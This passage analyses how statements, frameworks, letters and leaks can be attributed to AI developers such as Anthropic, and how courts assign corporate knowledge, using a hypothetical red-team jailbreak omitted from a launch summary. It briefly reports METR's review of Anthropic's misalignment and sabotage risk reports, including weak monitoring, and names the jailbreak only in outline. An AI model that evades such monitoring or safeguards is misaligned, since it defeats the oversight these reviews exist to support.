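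Her definition is hard for outsiders to apply, because companies and their spokespeople usually agree in private on what a spokesperson may say for the company. The public has to go by signs such as the speaker's job title, the company's website or the word "we". This is a good reason to hold a company to a statement that merely looked authorised, if the company knew about it and didn't correct it.

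A company that regrets a statement can disown it or retract it. Disowning it means saying that the speaker had no authority, so the company never made the assertion. Retracting it means admitting that the company made the assertion and withdrawing it, as Microsoft did when Shaw corrected himself. If companies could disown whatever turned out badly, they would never be answerable for statements they regretted. A company should therefore be able to disown a statement only if the speaker lacked the authority to make it at the time.

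### What each source commits the company to

A company owes the public a correction if a factual claim it made turns out to be false, and an explanation if it breaks a promise. The usual sources for a developer's position create these obligations to different degrees.

| Source | What it commits the company to | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Following the published rules until it publishes new ones | The company can rewrite the rules |
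| System card or risk report | The findings and conclusions about a particular model | They hold for one date and one version |
| Authorised spokesperson | The words used, on subjects within the spokesperson's remit | The answer may be narrower than the question |
| Chief executive's essay | Any decisions it announces as the company's | Arguments in the first person may be only the author's |
| Staff research paper | Usually nothing, since the authors answer for it | The company may adopt the conclusion later |
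| Staff letter | Nothing, unless the company endorses it | Signatories agree only on the shared text |
| Leak | Nothing | It may be partial, old or one person's opinion |

The table ranks sources by how firmly they bind the company, not by how much they reveal. A leaked memo does not bind a company to anything, but it may be much better evidence of what an executive believes than a framework the same executive approved.

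Some critics would put frameworks lower. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". He later wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He would expect the developer to change a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. The first remark goes too far, because Anthropic's policy includes duties that outsiders can check, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. But he is right that a promise is weak if the company can revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

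System cards bind a company to fairly exact wording, and a company may correct them with a care that few would give to a spokesperson's remark. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic at first described a commitment to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after its first round of corrections, it changed this to "all future frontier models", to match what it had promised in the earlier card. The added word narrows the commitment, since a cheap model might one day surpass Opus 4.5 without being near the frontier.

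A company can also adopt its researchers' conclusion as its own. In July 2026, Anthropic posted on X that "our own research on recursive self-improvement" (the use of AI to build better AI) pointed to the need for tools to pace development. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, quoted the post. After that post, a writer could accurately attribute the conclusion to Anthropic rather than only to its researchers.

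The same month, Anthropic published *Our position on open-weights models*, about models that anyone can download and run. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Amodei's statement there that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Although the chief executive wrote it, this is a company assertion, because the title uses "our" and the sentence names Anthropic as its subject. A single earlier call for a ban would refute it, provided the call was official and not just an Anthropic researcher's own.

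### Personal argument and company decisions in Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on his personal website and switches between "I" and "we" throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, described it as a combination of distinct sections and discussed the opening argument, the proposals for legislation and the company's voluntary actions separately. A reader who wants to know Anthropic's position also has to consider these parts separately.

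The company's actions are the easiest to attribute. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage of Amodei's essay, which begins "We recently decided". Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statements that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if needed. Although the essay appeared on Amodei's own site, the decision is Anthropic's, because he was one of the two officers who normally settle such plans and he described the decision as already made.

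Elsewhere Amodei writes for himself, as when he says "I continue to think" that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. An Anthropic employee could disagree with that without contradicting the company. But in the same passage he writes that it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". "We" presumably means Anthropic here, which would make this a promise by the company. The promise is very weak, because he doesn't say whose change of mind would count or what evidence would cause it. If most of the safety staff stopped believing that AI could be built safely but the chief executive still believed it, the company could deny that "we" had come to believe differently.

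The proposals for legislation fall in between. Amodei introduces them with "I believe", but he also calls Anthropic's actions "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". This justifies saying that Anthropic supports his five principles, which include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, but not attributing every detail of the proposals to the company.

What a company's leader advocates can differ widely from what the company decides. Amodei suggests that the law should make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the shorter one by about two weeks. Someone who reported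 that "Anthropic waits 60 days" would therefore exaggerate the effect of the company's policy about fourfold.

Lifland also thinks Amodei believes that the right choices could make the risks very small without international coordination, though he notes that Amodei "doesn't explicitly say this". He inferred it from how little Amodei writes about coordination in the essay. This may be a good guess about Amodei's opinion, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has a position on the question.

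One could object that a chief executive can't have private views about his company's central business, because investors, officials and staff will act on whatever he writes, and he knows it. The objection is strongest where an author has used the same outlet for official news before, as Amodei had when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) in September. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks earlier, so a misleading statement could carry legal risks on any website. The essay argues in the first person that developers must slow down, but it also commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. The company later published its own update on those evaluators, which confirmed that the commitment was Anthropic's. Anthropic could avoid ambiguity about the rest of the essay by publishing its decisions separately under its own name.

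### The employees' letter

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a clear case of what Lackey calls coordinated assertion. Its signatories, who work at frontier AI companies, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan noted on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). A copy of the list made that day includes 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 2026).

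Amodei signed, with his job title after his name, and so did several of Anthropic's co-founders. His signature on a contract would bind Anthropic, but his signature here did not, because he was one of more than a thousand employees making a statement of their own. His title was there only to identify him. Similarly, the signature of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not commit OpenAI.

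Any company position has to come from how the employers responded. Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, but the posts The Standard quotes are more limited. Anthropic comes close to the letter by mentioning the need for tools to pace development. OpenAI says only that development may "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world will need to pace it, which someone could believe without wanting the US government to support an international effort now. But OpenAI's link to the letter is stronger than its post suggests. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording, which also makes it misleading to describe the letter as a revolt by OpenAI's staff.

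Google neither adopted the letter nor disowned it. It responded with a general statement about developing AI safely, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026). Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, signed the letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on the same day Mark Zuckerberg presented wide access to "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Zhao's signature doesn't show that Meta wants to pace AI. Nor does it show that he disagrees with Zuckerberg, because one can favour wide access and still want the means to slow development.

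Dozens of the letter's signatories added comments, under a notice that these are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His comment goes well beyond the shared text, so quoting it as the letter's message attributes it to more than a thousand people who may disagree.

### The dispute of 25 November

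In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and a news site argued publicly over the reporting of employees' views. Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a consensus had developed among "some employees" at Anthropic that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. The article's first sentence calls this "a common view inside Anthropic", and the web page's title calls it an "Anthropic vision". Readers who saw only the title would have attributed to the company a view that the sources had attributed to some of its staff.

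The evidence best supports the narrower claim about what some colleagues think, which people familiar with internal discussions can report. Mills also cites a slide from several years ago, made public through litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide shows only that someone once presented this description to colleagues. It would count as a company position only if its author had authority and there were some sign that the company adopted it, and even then it would be out of date.

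Amodei's remarks are better evidence, though mainly of his own views. In February he told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to hand decisions to AI. He has also said that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied in the article that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then denied on X that he believed people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion absurd (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, explained that Amodei opposed handing governance to AI but had more mixed views about automating particular tasks, such as driving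 a car or designing a cancer drug.

The denial is compatible with the core of the report, because Amodei's post described his own beliefs and Mills had reported those of some employees. Amodei also rejected the surrender of free will, whereas the employees, according to the sources, favour handing over some authority, which critics fear would lead to that surrender. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, though Castro reports that he cited essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting, which it could do without calling Amodei a liar.

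Anthropic did not need to disown its employees' view, since nobody had asserted it on the company's behalf. The firmest company position in the exchange is the spokesperson's statement about Claude's training, which is consistent with Claude's constitution. That statement covers how Claude should behave towards the people who oversee it now, not whether humanity should ever hand authority to AI. In the exchange, the chief executive answered that second question and some of his staff expressed a contrary view.

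### Dissent that a company publishes

Outsiders don't have to rely on anonymous sources if a company publishes its internal disagreements. Anthropic tried this in October 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) published the report with two reviews it had requested. One was by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, employees whose job is to look for flaws in the company's safety arguments, and the other was by METR, an outside evaluation group. The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible.

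In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author said that the stress-testing team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many results. The stress-testing team disputed some of the report's framings but agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic wrote that the main report team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern in them. The main report team thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

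Presenting dissent separately let readers distinguish Anthropic's conclusion from the objections of people inside the company. A merged text would have hidden those objections or turned them into vague qualifications. METR had also received an unredacted draft of the internal review, so it could have noticed if the published version had left out a serious criticism.

However, the pilot was an easy test. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not cross the relevant capability threshold, so no decision under its policy depended on the report, and the reviewers accepted the main conclusion. A company needs more resolve to publish an internal review in which the reviewers conclude that a model already on sale is too dangerous.

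Outside review can also show that a published position is out of date. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the public one from 11 February and a newer one it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the newer version's content. Until that happened, the best statement of Anthropic's reasoning was the unpublished version.

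METR agreed with Anthropic in a much more qualified way in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

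"METR agrees that the risk is low" is therefore true but leaves out what matters most for the next model. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, each more capable model weakens the case that it is low, even if the safeguards stay just as good. Publishing a review like this one doesn't mean that a company shares the reviewer's opinion, but it does show that the company was warned.

### Formal dissent at the NRC and NASA

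Two US agencies have given dissenting staff a procedure. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, an employee who thinks that an established agency position is wrong can file a differing professional opinion. Under the agency's Management Directive 10.159, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The employee tries to settle the matter informally, then submits the objection in writing.
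2. A senior manager appoints a small panel that had no part in the disputed decision. The employee can propose one of its members.
3. The panel investigates and reports, and the manager decides.
4. The employee can appeal to a higher official, and can ask the agency to publish the file once the case is over.

A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, lets staff object to a document before the agency adopts it.

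In July 2013, Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion about newly studied earthquake faults nearby. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand the shaking those faults might cause. The NRC rejected his view in 2014 and then rejected his appeal. The public knew only the agency's official position until the Associated Press obtained the document and reported on it in August 2014, more than a year after Peck filed it.

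The procedure can be slow. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, raised concerns about cracked steam-generator tubes in the early 1990s, and an advisory committee did not report on them until 2001. Some staff have also told the agency that they expect filing an objection to damage their careers. The procedure does little to protect them, because managers normally know who filed an objection.

NASA strengthened its dissent process after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, an engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email warning of grave hazards from possible damage to the wing, but he never sent it. Under NASA's current rules for managing space flight programmes, a person who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or lodge a formal dissent. Both sides then write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take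 it to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing as far as NASA's administrator.

NASA had already recorded dissent at the top in June 2006. Its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both registered "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight in July went well, but that doesn't show that the two objectors were wrong about the odds. Outsiders could accurately say that NASA accepted the risk to the vehicle over the recorded objections of two senior officials.

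Scolese and O'Connor were unusually well placed to object. A junior engineer has to draft the joint account with more powerful people, often just before a deadline, and whoever makes the final decision is also responsible for the schedule. NASA's process would still suit an AI developer better than the NRC's, because it can run before a launch. A panel that takes months to report would usually finish after customers had the model. Both procedures require somebody with authority to answer the dissenter, but neither gives the dissenter a veto.

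### Whether to put names on the record

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that developers record every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. It would cover earlier choices as well as releases, because a choice such as which incidents to class as minor can make a release almost inevitable.

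Under the proposal, the public would read a summary that includes the name of the person who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it. An independent supervisor would read the full record and keep the challengers' names private, so that junior staff could object without suffering for it. The record would also include the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

This could make people too cautious. Suppose staying silent before a disaster would hurt a reviewer 49 times as much as objecting needlessly. The reviewer would then do best to object whenever the chance of disaster was above 2 percent. If most decisions carried a 3 percent risk, reviewers would object to nearly all of them, and an executive could no longer tell which objections were serious. Named decision-makers have a similar incentive to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to a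 surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

Naming people who object can discourage them from speaking up. If a needless objection would hurt a reviewer as much as a missed disaster, the reviewer has reason to speak up only when disaster is more likely than not. The employees' letter gives some indication of how much people value anonymity, since 267 of its first 1,134 signatories withheld their names even though it asked for no pause and several of their bosses had signed it. Some may simply have wanted privacy, but this still supports the proposal's plan to name decision-makers while shielding objectors.

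*Who Can Say No?* proposes that later reviews judge the decision and not its outcome, to limit defensive caution. An executive who disclosed the evidence, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic would have a defence even if the decision turned out badly. According to the paper, this would reduce defensive caution but not eliminate it, and a complex failure may not be traceable to one person.

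The other worry is lawsuits, since a file showing a dated warning, a named executive and a decision to override is close to what a plaintiff would want to find. A company's lawyers might therefore advise staff to raise concerns only by phone. But the absence of a formal record doesn't keep dissent out of court. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman and the "god in a box" slide both became public through litigation, and neither came from an official dissent procedure. Informal documents also tend to show the complaint without the company's answer. Having both on file would help a careful company, and the harm to a careless one is hardly an argument against the record.

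On balance, the case for keeping a record is good if challengers are safe, though three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The proposal is weakest on challengers' safety because it relies on an independent supervisor that does not exist yet. Until one does, a company that kept such a record would presumably hold the challengers' names itself, which would protect a junior reviewer from the public but not from her manager. Meanwhile, a developer could publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is one of the numbers the paper proposes. That would expose nobody, although a company could inflate the figure by counting trivial changes.

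## How the law attributes knowledge and intent to a company

A plaintiff who finds a written warning in a company's files still has to show that the company knew what was in it. A court can question the employee who wrote the warning and the executive who never read it, but the company has no mind of its own to examine. Courts therefore use attribution rules to determine whose acts or states of mind count as the company's.

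The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, decided *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* in 1995. Giving its judgment, Lord Hoffmann wrote that "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such". In his view, any claim about what a company did is a claim about whose act counts as the company's. The company's constitution supplies the primary rules for deciding this, for example that a board resolution is the company's decision. General rules, such as the law of agency, let employees act for the company. When neither kind of rule suits a particular statute, the court has to work out a special one. Hoffmann's view resembles that of philosophers who deny that groups have minds, though he had no doubt that companies could be liable.

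A hypothetical case can test the rules. A developer's red team (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) discovers a prompt that defeats the safeguards against help with cyberattacks, and describes it in a long report. The testing manager writes a two-page summary for the chief executive and leaves the flaw out. The chief executive reads only the summary and approves the model's release. The communications office, working from the same summary, writes, "We know of no way around our cybersecurity safeguards," and the chief executive approves that statement as well.

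The testers know about the flaw but haven't seen the sentence, and the chief executive has seen the sentence but doesn't know about the flaw. The manager may have forgotten the flaw or hidden it to protect the launch date. Because the sentence is about the company's knowledge, the choice of attribution rule affects both whether it is false and whether it is a lie.

### The directing mind and its exceptions

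The narrowest rule attributes to a company only the knowledge and intent of the people who direct it, whom judges call its "directing mind and will". The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In September 1969 a Tesco shop in Northwich advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the marked-down packets sold out, an assistant restocked the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager, and a pensioner had to pay full price. That morning the manager had written "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf.

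Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords accepted the defence and treated the manager as legally someone other than Tesco. He ran one of several hundred shops, Tesco had trained and supervised him properly, and it had not delegated to him the task of making sure its system worked.

Six weeks after the decision, a minister told the Commons that it had not significantly affected the protection the Act gave. An MP, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, objected that nobody had expected a large company to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). He had identified a real weakness, because the more layers of management a company has, the less its directors know about what happens at the bottom and the harder the company is to convict. The decision is easier to defend, because Tesco had to prove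 that its supervision was good, and fining a company that took every reasonable precaution is unlikely to make it more careful.

Under the directing-mind rule, the invented developer did not know about the flaw. The testing manager is in much the same position as the shop manager, and her two pages correspond to his "O.K."

*Meridian* is the main exception. Two investment managers, Koo and Ng, used funds under Meridian's management to help a group buy 49 percent of a New Zealand company. A statute required anyone with a substantial shareholding to disclose it as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian's board and managing director knew nothing of the purchase, but the Privy Council attributed Koo's knowledge to the company because he had bought the shares with its authority. It did not matter whether he was Meridian's directing mind. The statute was meant to produce prompt disclosure, and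 if only the board's knowledge had counted, a board could have avoided disclosure by paying as little attention as possible to its investment managers.

Hoffmann warned against applying this too broadly. A company that authorises an employee to drive a lorry isn't automatically guilty of manslaughter if he kills someone by driving recklessly. In criminal cases, English courts treat *Tesco* as the default and use *Meridian* only when a statute's words or policy require it, according to IndiaCorpLaw's *Court of Appeal* (2011).

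Whether the developer knew about the flaw could therefore depend on which statute applies. If a law required developers to report serious flaws promptly, the testers' knowledge should count, since they find the flaws. If a law prohibited knowingly deceiving customers, a court might look at what the person responsible for the statement knew. This flexibility makes sense, but a company may not learn whose knowledge counts until a judge decides.

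Parliament has since widened corporate liability beyond *Tesco* for some crimes. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organisation is guilty of an economic offence, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, whatever their job title. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, extends the rule to all criminal offences, though the 2023 Act already covers any fraud in the invented case.

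A manager who runs one of several testing teams would probably not count as a senior manager, but the head of all safety work might. The senior manager must personally commit the offence, so a court can't combine what the manager knew with what the chief executive said.

Under a separate offence in the same Act, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee of any seniority commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. If the testing manager's deception amounted to fraud, the developer would have to defend how it checks its summaries.

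### Adding up what employees know

American courts attribute much more to companies. An employer there is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and for crimes too if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the employer. Being liable for someone else's wrong is different from having done it, a distinction that Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, takes from two Australian judges. A company that merely has to pay for an employee's lie has not necessarily lied itself. But American courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's own.

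In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved a further step. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

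The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew within the scope of his job. She also stated the collective knowledge rule, under which the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

The bank objected that the jury could convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit answered that large companies divide knowledge into small parts, and that a company can't plead innocence on the ground that no single person put those parts together.

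That answer is convincing about knowledge but not about intent. If three people each know a harmless fragment, combining the fragments doesn't produce a decision to break the law. The trial judge partly allowed for this by also requiring the jury to find that the bank had acted wilfully. Jurors could find wilfulness if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

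There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, had once deliberately not reported McDonough because he was "a good customer". The bank had also told branch managers and head tellers in an internal memo that several transactions adding up to more than $10,000 in a day had to be reported. The prosecution may therefore not have needed the collective knowledge rule. Yet Murphy, another head teller and McDonough were all acquitted, and only the bank was convicted. That outcome is hard to explain if a company's guilt is just the guilt of its employees, but easier to explain if the jury blamed the bank for its indifference.

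Other courts have been warier. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a jury instruction in a case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. The instruction let jurors combine what several innocent employees knew to find that the company had knowingly committed fraud.

Each tester knew all of the flaw, so the collective knowledge rule isn't needed to show that the invented developer knew about it. The rule matters to whether the developer knew that its sentence was false. The testers knew about the flaw and the communications office knew about the sentence, so the company knew both if its knowledge is the sum of what its employees knew. But if the manager forgot the flaw, nobody tried to deceive anyone, and a prosecutor would have to show that the developer was flagrantly indifferent to whether its public statements matched its test results.

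### Whose intent counts in securities fraud

Investors who sue a company for fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 must show, among other things, that it made a false or misleading statement about something important and did so with scienter. Scienter means an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, though recklessness is often enough. Investors must also give specific facts that make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation.

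American appeals courts disagree about whose scienter counts as the company's. The Sixth Circuit compared their answers in *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014):

- In *Southland* (2004), the Fifth Circuit counted only the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information or wording for it.
- In *City of Monroe* (2005), the Sixth Circuit itself counted a chief executive's knowledge although the investors had not linked him to the statement. Some of its wording suggested that any employee's knowledge would do.
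- In *Tellabs* (2008), the Seventh Circuit held that investors can sometimes show a company's scienter without naming the guilty person. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, someone who approved the announcement must have known it was false.

The Sixth Circuit objected that under the narrowest approach a company could protect itself by keeping its departments from sharing information, while under the broadest it could be liable for a statement about a product because a junior employee in another country knew it was false. The court settled on a test that considers the knowledge and intent of the person who made the statement, anyone who helped to prepare or approve it, and any director or senior manager who later ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated it.

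Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in its annual reports that it believed its billing complied with the law in all material respects. Investors sued, alleging that it had learned otherwise from internal audits. Because the statement was an opinion, they had to show that the relevant people actually knew it was false, and recklessness was not enough. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because they had not shown this.

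If the testing manager hid the flaw, both *Southland* and the Sixth Circuit's test would probably attribute her intent to the developer, because the communications office used her summary. Neither test would attribute her intent to the developer if the office had written the sentence without it. The testers arguably supplied information too, but they did not intend to deceive anyone.

The two tests would give different results if the chief executive learned of the flaw a week after the launch and left the sentence on the website. Under the Sixth Circuit's test, his tolerance of a false statement would be evidence of the company's scienter. *Southland* focuses on the people behind the statement when it was made, and he did not know of the flaw at that point.

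*Tellabs* would help investors only if the flaw were widely known inside the company. They could make a strong case if the attack had worked nine times out of ten and the whole safety department had been discussing it, but not if three testers had found it the night before the summary was due.

### Reading intent from a company's systems

All these rules start with people, but Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes starting with the company's systems. Under her model, Systems Intentionality, a company reveals its state of mind through the procedures, policies and practices it actually uses, even where these differ from its handbook.

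Bant illustrates the idea with a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. A broken food processor might explain this once, but if the cook makes pancakes every week and never changes the method, the natural conclusion is that the cook means to make them. A relative who cracked the eggs might have thought they were for an omelette, but that would not change what the cook intended. Bant also thinks a company that calls the normal working of its own system a mistake should have to prove it.

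Australia's highest court used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered courses funded by government student loans. It removed two enrolment safeguards, knowing that without them more unsuitable or unwitting students would stay enrolled until the fees fell due. The court unanimously held that the college had acted unconscionably, and that an executive who was acting chief executive for part of the period was liable as an accessory (Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*). Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* points out that the finding did not require evidence that the decision-makers wanted students to suffer.

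Two of the seven judges adopted reasoning close to Bant's, and she thinks two more arguably endorsed part of it. Justice Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, while Justice Gordon accepted that a system can also develop through practice. Bant prefers Justice Gordon's broader view, because otherwise executives could deny responsibility for practices they rewarded but never formally approved.

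Under this model, a court would check whether the developer's earlier summaries had also left out serious flaws. Suppose the red team had recorded 12 serious flaws over two years. If the summaries had included the other 11, the omission would look like a mistake. If they had included none, the summaries would be keeping serious flaws from their readers, and the developer would have to explain why it kept using them.

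The model would be especially useful if an AI system had written the summary, because there would be no manager whose memory or motives a court could examine. Bant argues that it often makes little sense to look for one when a process is automated. A court could instead look at how the company had set up the system. An instruction to list only problems that would block the launch would be good evidence that the company did not want to know about the others.

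The main risk is that a court will mistake carelessness for intent. Companies keep using bad procedures because nobody has time to fix them, and a summary that always omits flaws could have started as a template copied from another department. Making the company prove that it made a mistake is reasonable when it has ignored complaints about the procedure. It is harder to justify in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove intent.

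### The omitted flaw under each rule

The table gives the likely answers to the question of whether the developer knowingly deceived the public.

| Rule | If the manager forgot the flaw | If the manager hid the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | No | No, because she does not direct the company |
| Rule fitted to the statute (*Meridian*) | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
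| UK senior-manager rule | No | Only if she is a senior manager and her conduct was fraud |
| American employer liability | No, although it knew about the flaw | Yes, if she acted partly for the company's benefit |
| Collective knowledge (*Bank of New England*) | Only if it was flagrantly indifferent | Yes |
| *Southland* | No | Yes, because her summary supplied the information |
| *Tellabs* | Only if senior staff must have known | Yes, if the facts point to deliberate deceit by someone |
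| Sixth Circuit | Only if a senior manager later learned of the flaw and let the sentence stand | Yes |
| Systems Intentionality | Only if summaries routinely left out flaws | Probably only if the company's practices encouraged it |

A company faces very little liability for deceit if its manager forgot something rather than lied about it, although the public receives the same false assurance in both cases. Customers harmed by an attack might do better to sue for negligence, because they would have to show that a careful developer would have caught the omission, but not that anyone knew about it.

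The rules also differ on whether the company knew about the flaw. In an American court it probably did, because the testers learned of the flaw while doing their jobs. Under the English rule in *Tesco* it did not, because nobody in senior management had heard of it. A journalist's report that "the developer knew" could therefore be correct under only one of these rules.

### When "we believe" misleads

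Companies often state a safety position as a belief. In 2015, in a different lawsuit against Omnicare, the US Supreme Court considered when a statement of belief can mislead investors. In its registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public, Omnicare had written that it believed its contracts complied with the law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

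In *Omnicare*, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can create liability if the company did not hold it, or if the company left out important facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015)). The court said an investor may expect that an opinion "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time" (quoted in SEC Actions' *Omnicare*).

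For example, "we believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead if the company had never consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that the government disagreed. According to JD Supra, the judges worried that companies would otherwise put "we believe" in front of everything to avoid liability. Justice Scalia disagreed on this point, arguing that an honestly held opinion could never create liability under section 11 (Pillsbury's *Supreme Court to Securities Issuers*).

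A company doesn't have to disclose every doubt, however. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* describes the court's example of a junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal. If six senior colleagues have approved it, the company can say that it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning his doubt, even if he later proves right. Reasonable investors know that opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence.

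Safety reviews will often resemble this. If a developer's reviewers have all studied the same tests and voted six to one, the developer could write "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" without reporting the dissent. But the omitted flaw is different. Calling a tester with a working attack one dissenter among seven would be misleading, because she has evidence that the six executives lack, and it conflicts with what a reader would take that statement to mean. Her report is also in the company's files, so the company possesses the information even if no executive has opened it.

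The invented developer would gain little by changing "we know of no way around our safeguards" to "we believe there is no way around our safeguards". The first statement is about the company's knowledge, so whether it is true depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The second is an opinion, but it could still mislead in a registration statement because it leaves out the red team's result.

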